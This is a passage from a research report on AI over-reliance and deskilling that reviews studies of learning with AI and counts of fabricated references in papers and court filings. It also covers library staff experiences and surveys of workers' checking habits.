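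As with the engineers, people who asked the AI for help with understanding did better afterwards than those who asked for answers. In the second experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they mainly used it to get answers solved 65% of the final questions. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants again chose how to use the AI. But Liu and colleagues note that in Bastani's trial, where students did not choose their version of the AI, one designed as a tutor partly avoided the harm.

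Liu and colleagues suggest that once people have seen AI finish a task in seconds, doing it themselves feels slower and harder than it used to. If so, the effect might build up with daily use or wear off after a few minutes. The experiments can't show which, because participants used AI for only about ten minutes and took the test straight away.

### Searching, cataloguing and legal research

No study found for this report measured how AI use affects people's unaided skill at searching, cataloguing, legal research or appraisal, the archivist's job of deciding which records to keep. Many professionals fear losing such skills, but their fear does not show whether the skills have declined. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) points out that records of AI use don't show this either, because they show what people do with AI and not whether they could do it alone.

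The closest evidence concerns what people learn from a search rather than how well they search. *From SERPs to Sound* (2026) cites an experiment in which a chat interface helped people learn more at first but not remember more later. In another experiment it cites, people were often confident in wrong answers after searching, particularly if they had used chat.

The colonoscopy results apply best to screening, where someone looks for a few important items among many and a tool marks the likely ones. A medical searcher who reads abstracts with AI suggestions on some days and without them on others is in much the same position as the Polish doctors. If those doctors did become less attentive on days without AI, the searcher might too. The results apply less well to a reference enquiry, in which the librarian chooses where to look and can look again.

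Learning to write database queries is like learning Trio in that beginners pick up the rules and concepts by using them. Working out why a query returned nothing useful is similar to debugging code. According to *From Search to GenAI Queries* (2026), access to a search system does not teach people to form good queries, judge sources or combine what they find, so they also need explicit teaching.

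The engineers without AI learned from their errors because faulty code often fails visibly, but a search that misses most of the relevant documents still returns a normal-looking list. A beginner who searches by hand for a year may therefore learn less than the coding experiment suggests, unless someone shows them what they missed. Experienced searchers can also overestimate the skill they stand to lose. The lawyers in Blair and Maron's study, who had no AI, greatly overestimated how much their searches had found.

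### Which skills are worth keeping

Some skills are reasonable to give up. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that when a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention elsewhere. They call this skill reallocation. For example, a doctor might spend less effort on watching every frame for polyps and more on exposing parts of the bowel that are hard to see. They compare it to the use of calculators and autopilot, and consider it unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is off or wrong.

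Their argument depends on doctors putting the freed attention to good use, which the Polish study did not measure. Levartovsky and Kopylov, in another letter, cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI. They take this to mean that doctors were waiting for the tool's marks instead of searching systematically. Similarly, when a library automates its subject headings, cataloguers may use the saved time to describe neglected collections or just to approve more headings per hour.

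Some loss of skill may be acceptable if the tool is nearly always available. The trials suggest that AI raises detection 8 percentage points above what doctors managed before they had it, while in Poland their unaided detection fell by 6 points. If both figures held at a clinic, it would find adenomas in more patients overall than before AI if it used the tool in more than 43% of examinations.

The gain from AI may be smaller than that. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some of the doctors in those trials had already become worse at detection without AI because they were used to having it. If this had lowered their unaided detection rate by the full 6 points, AI would add only 2 points to the original rate, and the clinic would have to use it in more than 75% of examinations to raise its overall detection rate above the original.

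The purpose of detection is to prevent cancer. HMP Global Learning Network reports a national study in which 0.11% of patients examined in the AI era developed bowel cancer between 6 and 36 months later, compared with 0.21% of similar patients examined before it. Other improvements over those years may have contributed. But if AI caused part of the difference, patients could be better off even if their doctors become worse at working without it.

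Accountants in a study that Lenharo describes had forgotten how to do several routine tasks after more than a decade with an automated system. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) suggests judging the practical importance of a lost skill by how likely the tool is to fail, for how long, and how important and urgent the work is. A library can wait a day for software that formats references, so its staff can safely forget the rules for placing commas. A hospital librarian who has to find evidence for a patient in intensive care may not be able to wait.

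A skill can also be worth keeping when the tool is working, because people need it to check the results. Someone who can build a complex query can run a second search by a different method and find documents that the AI missed. Formatting references by hand offers no such benefit, since other software can check the format. As tools become more reliable, being able to check their results matters less for routine enquiries but still matters a great deal where a single missing document could change a decision.

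Other skills matter because people build on them. Liu and colleagues make this argument about fractions, which a calculator can handle but students need to understand before they can learn algebra. Reading long reports closely may play a similar role in an analyst's training. Experienced analysts who ask for a summary already know how to recognize a weak argument, but trainees who have only read summaries may not.

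*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* also allows that some skills are valuable in themselves. An archivist may enjoy reading old handwriting and regard it as part of the profession, even if software transcribes it more accurately. That is a good reason for the archivist to keep practising, but a weaker reason for an employer to pay for the time.

Not everyone on a staff has to keep every skill. If ten searchers each spend two hours a month building queries by hand, the practice takes 240 hours a year. Limiting it to two searchers reduces that to 48 hours and still leaves the library with people who can check the AI's searches or take over from it. Those two could help the other eight with an occasional difficult search, but probably couldn't do the whole department's work during a long AI outage.

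## Fabricated references in published papers, court filings and reports

Fabricated references are among the few AI errors that researchers can count in finished work. People may disagree about whether a summary is misleading, but a search will usually show whether a cited article exists. Researchers can also run the same search on papers written before ChatGPT to learn how many references had no match before chatbots could have invented them.

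The people who made these errors were doing real work under their own names, unlike the participants in most of the experiments. They could have found each error with a short search, so including a fabricated reference was over-reliance on AI unless someone invented it on purpose.

### Counting references that match nothing

The largest count, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three of these hold preprints, which authors post without waiting for peer review: arXiv (mainly mathematics, physics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities). The fourth, PubMed Central, holds peer-reviewed journal articles, and the researchers took a random tenth of its recent papers.

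The researchers first looked up each title in an index built from two scholarly databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, allowing for small differences in wording. This matched 95.1% of the references. An LLM then set aside items that were not academic works, and the researchers repaired titles that their software had misread, which cut the unmatched share to 1.54%. They searched Google Scholar for the rest.

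Many of the references that still had no match were real. Badly formatted entries and obscure works had always gone unmatched, at a fairly steady rate until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated that rate as normal error and counted only the rise above it as fabricated, without labelling individual references. If 1% of an archive's references had no match in 2022 and 1.4% had none in 2025, they would estimate that 0.4% of the 2025 references were fabricated.

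| Archive | References examined | Estimated share fabricated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.39% (1 in 256) | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.21% (1 in 476) | 478 |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 1.91% (1 in 52) | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 19.2 million | 0.27% (1 in 370) | 8,140 |

They estimate 146,932 fabricated references for the whole of 2025. Their data stop in August, so they assume that the trend continued to December. PubMed Central supplies 64% of the August total, and the researchers appear to have reached that number by multiplying their sample result by ten.

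The method also assumes that the level of ordinary mismatches stayed the same. If authors began citing more works that the databases miss, such as very new preprints, the estimate would wrongly include those citations as fabricated. But the share of unmatched references was flat for almost three years before it climbed, and it is higher in fields whose abstracts show more signs of LLM writing. The correlation is only moderate (0.44), but LLMs probably played a substantial part in the rise.

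Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The researchers checked only titles, so a real title with invented authors counts as a match. A title also counts as a match if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it, even if the work does not exist and the papers copied the reference from one another.

### Checking by hand

Some smaller studies confirmed each fabricated reference individually. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined 17,842 papers from six conferences on language processing. Their software flagged 2,950 papers with at least one title it could not match, and the researchers then searched for those works themselves. They confirmed fabricated references in 295 papers, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. The 2025 figure is 2.6% of that year's papers, and it is a minimum because the researchers checked only references that mentioned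 these conferences or arXiv.

Nine out of ten flagged papers had no confirmed fabrication. Scanning errors and slight differences in titles caused many of the false alarms. Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027), in *Testing Our Foundations*, had similar trouble with papers on computing education. They inspected 828 references whose authors looked wrong, and in 229 cases the error was in the publisher's database rather than the printed paper. After repeated searches, they confirmed 17 fabricated references in the 2026 proceedings of one leading symposium, up from 3 in 2025. The 17 references appeared in 2.3% of the 2026 papers.

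Sakai and colleagues also warn against assuming that an author who cites a non-existent work used AI. People copy references from Google Scholar, reference managers and one another, so an author who has never used a chatbot can still cite a fake reference that a chatbot generated.

### What moderators and journals let through

arXiv's moderators screen submissions before posting them, though they do not set out to check references. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected, and found that these had a much higher rate of fabricated references than accepted ones. Manuscripts with invented references probably have other faults that moderators do notice. Even so, 78.8% of the fabricated references passed moderation, simply because so many more papers are accepted than rejected.

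The researchers then found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references. After peer review and editing, 85.3% of the fabricated references in the preprints remained. The sample excludes preprints that no journal accepted, so journals may stop more than 15% of fabricated references overall. The result suggests that few people look up a paper's references once a journal has decided to publish it. Fabricated references appeared in journals of high and middling impact as well as in obscure ones, although the top tenth had markedly fewer.

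A fabricated reference can start to look real once it is published. Google Scholar creates entries for works found only in other papers' reference lists, and Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of entries that match no actual publication. A librarian who finds such an entry can tell that someone cited the work, but a citation is now weaker evidence that the work exists.

### Whose names the references carry

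Fabricated references tend to credit people who are already prominent. Zhao and colleagues searched for real researchers whose names matched those in fabricated arXiv references. The researchers they found had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those credited in real references from the same month and field. They were also somewhat more likely to have male names.

The genuine references in the same papers also leaned towards prominent authors. This may matter more, because it is a form of omission that looking up every reference would not expose.

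The evidence that AI caused this skew is weaker. People who cited fabricated works had published far less before 2023 than comparable authors, 62% less on arXiv. Newcomers to a field may cite its famous names even without a chatbot. The comparison papers came from the same field and month, but not from equally inexperienced authors.

### Why an audit in The Lancet found far fewer

Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers that appeared in PubMed Central between January 2023 and February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers, according to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026). In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. By 2025 the figure was one paper in 458, and among papers from early 2026 (up to mid-February) it was one in 277.

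These figures count papers, while Zhao and colleagues' rates count references, but they can be roughly compared. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper on average, so about one reference in 7,700 was fabricated. Zhao and colleagues estimated a rate of one in 370 for the same archive a few months earlier, about twenty times as high.

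Much of the gap probably comes from where each team started. Topaz and colleagues took the identification number attached to a reference, fetched the record it led to and compared the two. An invented reference may have no such number, which would put it among the about 29 million references that the team collected but did not verify. The team also filtered the suspicious references to remove false alarms, and called one fabricated only if they could not find its title in any of four databases. Such filters also discard some real fabrications. Rock-Torcivia (2026) reports in *Analyses find thousands of scientific papers with AI-generated errors* that Topaz described the results to *Nature* as "conservative underestimates".

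Zhao and colleagues' figure includes the fabrications that such filters would discard, but also the effect of anything else that made references harder to match after 2022. Denny and colleagues consider both studies good at showing large changes but too broad to attribute the results to AI without careful checking by hand. The true rate in PubMed Central is probably between one in 7,700 and one in 370. In the hand-checked language-processing papers from 2025, at least one in about 1,600 references was fabricated, which is also within this range, though that field may use AI more than medicine does.

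The studies agree much better on direction and timing. Topaz and colleagues measured a twelvefold rise from 2023 to the end of 2025. It began in mid-2024, when Zhao and colleagues' estimates also started to climb most steeply. Papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so work written with the first popular chatbots would have appeared in large numbers at about that time.

The audit could not establish that chatbots were the cause. Topaz and colleagues mention other possible causes, including paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or poor manuscripts, and changes in journal indexing. For example, two authors appeared together on 11 papers in a single surgical journal in 2025, and those papers contained 15 fabricated references. Paper mills can use LLMs too, so the explanations overlap. But a fraudster who doesn't care whether a reference exists is not over-relying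 on AI, and no study has measured how many of the cases involve this kind of fraud.

Most affected papers contain only one or two fabricated references (91% in the Lancet audit), so the fabrications are hard to catch. If one reference in a list of 40 is false, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes a urology article in which 18 of the 30 references checked did not exist. Five random searches would almost certainly have exposed that article.

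Some of the affected papers could influence treatment. They include 79 systematic reviews and 28 clinical trial studies, according to Rock-Torcivia. By the time of the audit, publishers had retracted or corrected only 1.6% of the affected papers, none of them because of the false references.

### Court filings

Opposing lawyers and judges have a reason to check the citations in court filings, and judges record what they find in their decisions. Charlotin's public database of these decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, describes the best-known one, *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers in a New York lawsuit against an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court asked about them, the lawyers supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

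In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, started a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, mostly invented cases. It also includes a few decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. He had identified 2,334 decisions by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*.

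Most of the filings came from people representing themselves. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October 2026 and counted 1,492 US decisions, 885 involving self-represented people and 587 involving lawyers. People who represent themselves often can't afford a lawyer and may lack access to a paid legal database, so some of them were less able than a lawyer to find the error.

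Pfefferkorn, in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, examined 114 US cases involving lawyers, decided up to October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% had two to 25 lawyers. A solo practitioner has no colleague to check a draft. But small firms also dominate the US legal profession, so these figures don't show that their lawyers submit AI-tainted filings more often.

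The usual consequence is mild. Of the 50 latest decisions in a January 2026 copy of Charlotin's database, 21 ended in a warning, including 16 of the 28 about self-represented people. Five ended in a fine or an order to pay costs. Vaquill found a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 US decisions about lawyers. Where those decisions stated an amount, the median was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

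Courts have been much harsher with lawyers who repeatedly file fabricated citations. In a trademark case described in Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026), 14 of the 60 cases in a lawyer's brief did not exist. He had put the brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and he filed more false citations after the judge warned him. The judge entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

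*Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes a Louisiana case in which a law clerk noticed fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft, written by the chatbot Claude. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge still found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented.

### Reading the trend in the courts

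By late December 2025 the database held 712 decisions, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Part of that growth reflects closer monitoring, since Charlotin began collecting cases that April, other people send them to him, and judges who had read about *Mata* had a new reason to check citations. The counts of published papers don't have this problem, because the researchers applied the same check to every year.

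The number of new cases has since fallen, according to Robert, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth up to late November. Closer monitoring cannot explain the fall, because it would uncover more cases. Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises an article in *Nature*, supports his point about the models.

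The figures for the latest quarters will probably look less encouraging once the count is complete. The database has gained about 1,620 decisions since late December 2025, but the four quarterly figures add up to only 1,390. The other 230 or so were presumably older decisions that Charlotin learned about late, and he will learn late about some recent ones too. Such additions could reverse the 6% fall from the first quarter to the second.

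Published papers may follow the same trend as court filings, but later, because a paper can take most of a year to appear. The available data end too early to show this. Zhao and colleagues' data stop in August 2025, and the Lancet audit's stop in February 2026, when the rate was still rising. Topaz has also pointed out that not everyone uses the newest models.

People can also come across an invented court case without opening a chatbot. In November 2026, High Court judges in England criticised a senior prosecutor for citing one. A Guardian article quoted in the blog post *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026) reported that the case came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

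The database misses an unknown number of cases. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) points out that many false citations go unnoticed, that judges don't mention every one they notice, and that most decisions come from state trial courts, whose rulings are hard to find. No one knows how many filings people prepare with AI either, so the count cannot be turned into an error rate.

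### Reports by consultancies and governments

Invented sources also appear in organisations' own reports. In June 2026 GPTZero, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, identified AI hallucinations in a KPMG report about AI, according to Hale's *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of...AI hallucinations* (2026). GPTZero benefits commercially from such findings, but anyone can look up a reference it disputes. A US government report on children's health also contained fake citations, which officials played down, according to a *Science* article cited by Zhao and colleagues.

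Nobody has counted such cases systematically. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in government reports, corporate documents and journalism than in science, which has better indexes and several layers of review. That is plausible but untested. As with archival records, failing to find a cited source is also weaker evidence that it was fabricated, because no database lists all the memos and web pages that reports cite.

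### Small shares of all references

Even by Zhao and colleagues' estimates, fewer than 1% of the references in arXiv, bioRxiv and PubMed Central are fabricated, and about 2% of those in SSRN. Charlotin, who has seen more of the legal cases than almost anyone, told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many, "all things considered". Errors in medical references also predate chatbots, and CIDRAP cites earlier reviews that found some error in about one in four. However, most readers can still find an article when its reference has a misspelt name or a wrong page number, whereas a fabricated reference has no article to find.

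These rates do not show how many fabricated references authors catch before publication, because no one has measured what share of references LLMs supply. Suppose LLMs supply 5% of an archive's references and invent a fifth of those. Without checking, 1% of all references would be fabricated, so a published rate of 0.39% would mean that authors had removed about 60% of the fabrications. If LLMs supplied only 2% of the references, the same published rate would mean that authors had caught almost none.

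Whether a reference exists is the easiest thing to check about it, so subtler errors may get through more often. An analysis of 3,609 errors in US court cases, reported in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), classed 53% as invented cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. These figures cover only errors that somebody noticed, so the subtler kinds are probably undercounted. Greenberg Traurig's *When The Robot Lies* (2026) describes a filing that cited a real case correctly but stated the opposite of its actual outcome.

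Reference-checking software would miss some AI errors because they don't involve a false statement about a source. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, cites a test in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points that their client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings.

Academic papers probably contain more misused references than invented ones, though nobody has counted them on the same scale. Tay's figures for "deep research" tools suggest that checking only whether each cited paper exists would miss most of a report's errors.

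Readers who find an invented reference can tell that nobody checked the list, which gives them a reason to distrust the rest of the document. As models stop inventing references, readers will lose this way of spotting careless work.

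## What library staff and other knowledge workers report

Librarians and archivists encounter invented references because readers who can't find a source ask them for it. Vergano reported in December 2025 that the Library of Virginia estimated ChatGPT was generating 15% of the library's emailed reference questions. Some of those questions cited publications or archival documents that did not exist.

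The 15% is the staff's own estimate, and it is not the share of questions that contain a false reference. Someone may ask ChatGPT to tidy up a sound question, for example because English is their second language, and an email written without AI may still include a reference that a chatbot invented.

At about the same time, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which runs heavily used research archives, warned readers in its *Important notice* that chatbots may invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and whole platforms. Vergano's examples include a "Journal of International Relief" and an "International Humanitarian Digital Repository", neither of which exists.

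The ICRC also assures readers that if they can't find a record, it is not necessarily withholding it. The citation may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or a chatbot may have invented the document. A reader who believes the chatbot could easily suspect a cover-up, so archivists may have to defend their institution as well as search for the record. The ICRC goes too far in its notice when it claims that AI tools always produce an answer, since some sometimes decline. But a reader given a detailed file number has no reason to think the tool should have declined.

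### Why ruling out a record takes longer than finding one

An archivist who finds a document can stop looking, but showing that it doesn't exist requires searching everywhere it might be. If a letter could be in any of 20 boxes and each box takes an hour to search, finding it will take ten or eleven hours on average, while showing that it doesn't exist will take all 20.

Archival material is also slow to handle. According to the ICRC's *The materiality of archives*, a single order may take several days to read. The ICRC asks readers to open one file at a time so that they don't put pages back in the wrong bundle. Because of such mistakes, a real document may be missing from its proper place, so a failed search never fully proves that a document doesn't exist.

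After a failed search, the chance that a record exists still depends on how likely it was to exist before the search. Suppose an archivist searches 90% of the places where a letter could be and finds nothing. If she was 90% sure beforehand that the reference to it was genuine, there is still a 47% chance that the letter exists. If she was only 10% sure, the chance is now about 1%, and she can reasonably stop.

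Archivists save time when they know where a reference came from. The Library of Virginia planned to ask researchers to vet their sources before sending a request and to say whether any came from AI. Without such a rule, an archivist can spend days on an unchecked reference that took a reader a minute to send.

### A reading list with ten invented books

Made-up books are easier to rule out, but one unchecked list can prompt requests at many libraries. In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer distributed a summer supplement that recommended 15 books. Only five were real, according to WBHM's *How an AI-generated summer reading list got published in major newspapers*. The other ten were made up and credited to well-known authors, such as *Tidewater Dreams* by Isabel Allende.

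The freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI and not checked the results. Fortune (2025) reported that King Features, which distributed the supplement, fired him. Nobody at the Sun-Times' owner had reviewed the supplement either. A spokesman said in 404 Media's *Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times* that the owner had wrongly assumed King Features would. Readers had even more reason to trust the list because it came from a newspaper.

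Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian quoted in Woodcock's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* (2025), had received requests for invented books since late 2022. The problem grew in the summer of 2025, when borrowers began asking for the same titles from the list. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, he now routinely looks titles up in WorldCat, a worldwide library catalogue. The summary also mentions a survey by the Library Freedom Project in which patrons became defensive when told that a book did not exist.

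Libraries can share the work of checking a list like this. Staff at one public library posted the list's titles online, where other librarians can find them, under the heading *What to Do with Fake Book Recommendations?* Archives can share less of this work because an invented letter or file number may turn up in only one request.

Librarians do the same kind of search when journals publish fabricated references. Retraction Watch describes a psychologist at the Royal Hallamshire Hospital in England who asked the hospital's librarian for help with a published paper whose references couldn't be found. The librarian said she expected this sort of thing on the wider internet, but not in reputable journals. The paper's author later supplied 25 sources that all appear to be real and said the paper's claims had not changed.

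### Verification and repair

Jinio and Lastimosa (2026), in *When AI Answers First, What Happens to Reference Work?*, asked whether such requests are changing the job. They started discussion threads on Reddit in April 2026 and analysed 19 comments from people working in academic, public, science and archival libraries. They concluded that AI is shifting librarians' work towards checking and correcting plausible but false information, rather than replacing librarians. Commenters also said they had adapted their routines and used AI selectively themselves.

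The 19 comments show that some library staff experience their work this way, but not how many do or how much time they spend on it. People who have just spent an afternoon searching for an article that doesn't exist are probably more likely to join such a discussion than people who haven't. Librarians also corrected garbled titles and wrong dates long before chatbots, so only the increase in this work is new, and the study didn't measure it. The conclusion that AI isn't replacing librarians has even less support, because people who still work in libraries are not well placed to report on jobs that have disappeared.

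### Routine use without much discussion

Library staff use AI for their own tasks and also deal with problems caused by other people's use of it. *When algorithms become colleagues* (2026) reports a survey of 100 academic library staff in India on whether AI has become a routine part of their work without anyone discussing it, which the researchers call "silent socialisation". They sent about 525 email invitations, some to invalid addresses, and also recruited through WhatsApp groups. They received 102 responses and kept 100. That is about 19% of the emails sent, but the response rate is unknown because they don't say how many people saw the WhatsApp messages.

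Respondents rated 35 statements on a five-point scale. The researchers used factor analysis, which groups statements that people tend to answer alike, and found seven groups. They conclude that staff increasingly experience AI as part of the infrastructure of their work.

The averages give that conclusion only limited support. Five of the seven were below 3, the middle of the scale. Staff agreed most that AI would remain part of their work (3.62), and they leaned slightly towards seeing it as a natural continuation of their own work (3.16). Quiet influence on decisions scored 2.95, unreflective use 2.76, and AI's place in the order of daily tasks 2.52. A single survey also can't show whether any of this is increasing.

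Technical and support staff scored about 0.8 points higher than chief librarians on both unreflective use of AI and how much it was part of their daily tasks. Chief librarians made up 46% of the sample, so the averages may understate how routine AI is for the people who do most of the cataloguing and searching. The gap may also mean that managers do not know how much their staff use AI. However, the researchers invited only people who had already encountered AI tools at work, which would push the scores up.

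Lewis, Cline and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Library*, surveyed US academic librarians through professional mailing lists. They received 289 responses, of which 246 were at least 95% complete, and analysed the 71 from librarians who serve science and engineering departments. The response rate can't be calculated because nobody knows how many people read the invitation. Although the paper was published in 2026, the survey ran in May and June 2024, so its results reflect an early stage of AI use.

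About 32% of these librarians described their own response to AI as positive, 27% as mixed, 23% as negative and 14% as neutral. Two-thirds had brought AI into their classes in some way, although one did so only to warn against it. About 42% said their university had issued no formal guidance, and 9% said it had. One respondent had hesitated to discuss AI in class because the institution gave no direction, and another said talking about it felt almost taboo.

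Such comments suggest that people adopt AI without much discussion, but they don't show that guidance would change anything. Lewis and colleagues found that a robust university policy did not predict how comfortable librarians were with AI. Access to support and tools better predicted whether librarians used it.

Staffing may also affect how librarians see AI. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Legitimate but Not Loved* (2026), academic librarians who have taken on extra routine tasks after job cuts often welcome AI as practical help, but where the cuts have been more severe, librarians are more likely to fear that it will erode the core of their profession. An understaffed library may therefore have good reason to use AI but little time to check its output.

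None of these surveys measured over-reliance, only attitudes and reported use.

### Confidence in the tool and critical thinking

The best-known survey of checking habits covers office work more broadly. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University recruited people online who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They dropped 14 of the 333 responses for low effort, and the remaining 319 people each described about three tasks, giving 936 usable examples. Only 23 participants worked in education or libraries, and 72% were under 35.

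Participants saw examples of critical thinking, such as checking the tone of an email or the accuracy of code, and then said whether they had thought critically for each task. They also rated how confident they were that the AI could do the task, that they could do it themselves without AI, and that they could evaluate the result.

They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. Each extra point of confidence in the AI, on a five-point scale, was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking. Halving the odds lowers a 60% chance to about 43%. People who were more confident in their own ability, or in their ability to evaluate the AI's output, were more likely to report critical thinking.

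General trust in AI made no detectable difference to whether people reported thinking critically, once the researchers accounted for confidence on the particular task. A records manager who is sceptical of AI in general may therefore still accept an AI summary without checking it, because they think AI is good at summarising.

Participants also compared how much effort six kinds of thinking took with and without AI. The table shows the share of examples in which each kind took less, the same or more effort with AI, excluding examples where that kind of thinking did not apply.

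| Kind of thinking | Less effort with AI | About the same | More effort with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling or finding facts | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Understanding and summarising | 79% | 16% | 5% |
| Applying knowledge to a problem | 69% | 26% | 5% |
| Breaking a problem down | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Putting ideas together | 76% | 19% | 5% |
| Judging quality | 55% | 29% | 16% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that people who use AI shift their effort from doing tasks to overseeing them, spending less time gathering information and more time verifying it, fitting it into their work and steering the AI. This conclusion rests mainly on what participants wrote. One lawyer, for example, wrote that ChatGPT tended to make up information that agreed with his argument, so he spent valuable time checking it.

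The ratings support a more modest claim. Of the activities rated, judging quality most often took more effort, but it took less in over half of the examples. Checking may therefore take up a larger share of a smaller total effort. The researchers acknowledge that some participants seem to have confused an easier task with less critical thinking.

### Why people did or didn't check

The survey's written answers are probably its most useful part for anyone who manages information work. Of the 319 participants, 114 described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 described checking the sources the AI had cited. One nurse compared a leaflet for diabetes patients with her hospital's guidelines. Other participants may have made these checks without mentioning them.

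Eighty-three people said they did not think critically because they trusted or relied on the AI, 55 because they considered the task trivial and 44 because they lacked time. A sales representative with a daily quota said he used AI to save time and had little left to think about the result. Another 58 people had trouble judging the answer, often because they did not know the subject well enough.

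Eleven people did not see checking as part of their job. One used ChatGPT to write marketing campaigns and left verification to others on the team. That works if those colleagues do check, but the Sun-Times' owner had similarly assumed that King Features was checking.

The link between confidence and critical thinking has several possible explanations. Confidence may lead people to check less, or people may have checked many answers, found them right, and become both more confident and less inclined to check. Easy tasks could also produce the link, because AI does them well and they require little thought. Lee and colleagues accounted for whether a task involved creating something, finding information or getting advice, but not for its difficulty. They say their analysis does not establish causation.

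Only the first explanation would give an employer a reason to lower people's confidence in the tool. If the second is right, checking less may be sensible as long as the tool stays as reliable as it was. If people are just thinking less about easy tasks, there may be nothing to fix. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because nobody examined the finished work for errors.

### Doctors and nurses who fear losing skills

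In a survey of 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States, 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling from AI. Ipsos conducted the survey from 11 to 14 March 2026 for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026). It recruited respondents from online panels, and the report gives no response rate.

The survey measured worry about lost skill, and there is much less measured evidence of the loss itself. Of the 254 patients the researchers also surveyed, 68% shared the concern. Patients can't observe their doctors' skills fading from the inside, so much of this worry probably comes from what people have read and heard about AI.

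Clinicians are using AI more despite the concern. The share of doctors who use it at work at least once a week rose from 38% in 2025 to 74% in 2026, and the share of nurses rose from 46% to 70%. A doctor can value a tool that summarises research and still worry about its long-term effects.

The clinicians' answers about checking are harder to interpret, because people often describe their habits as better than they are and nobody compared these answers with what the clinicians did. In Wolters Kluwer (2026), the company's announcement of the survey results, 77% of clinicians said they double-check AI answers against original sources or trusted databases. But 73% were somewhat or very confident that they could tell whether an answer was clinically valid without an outside source. In the Pakistani trial, even doctors trained to evaluate AI output made worse diagnoses when its advice was flawed.

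Wolters Kluwer also has a commercial interest in the subject because, as Healthcare Dive points out, it sells an AI product that supports clinical decisions. Since the company sells expert-checked content, it benefits from a finding that clinicians want experts to check AI content. This interest may have influenced which questions the survey included, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Only 27% of clinicians were aware of their organisation's AI policy, and 35% of those, or about one clinician in ten overall, knew of guidelines for checking accuracy.

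Peter Bonis, Wolters Kluwer's chief medical officer, told Healthcare Dive that more clinicians may be unable to identify a bad answer than the survey suggests. An AI tool could cite one accurate study and leave out others that point to a different treatment. A doctor who looked up only the cited study could then truthfully report in a survey that she had checked the answer and found no error.

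## When the tool fails, changes or is withdrawn: case studies

A lost skill is hard to notice until the tool that replaced it changes, stops returning answers or is withdrawn.

A practice is fragile if it works only while one tool is available, unchanged and returning answers, and nobody has tested another way to do the job. A practice can be fragile even when nobody over-relies on the tool. A cataloguer who checks every subject heading that an AI suggests is relying on it appropriately, but her library's practice is still fragile if nobody there can assign headings without the suggestions. An untested alternative gives little protection. For example, a manual procedure from 2019 may need a database that the library has since cancelled.

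### The accountants who lost their software

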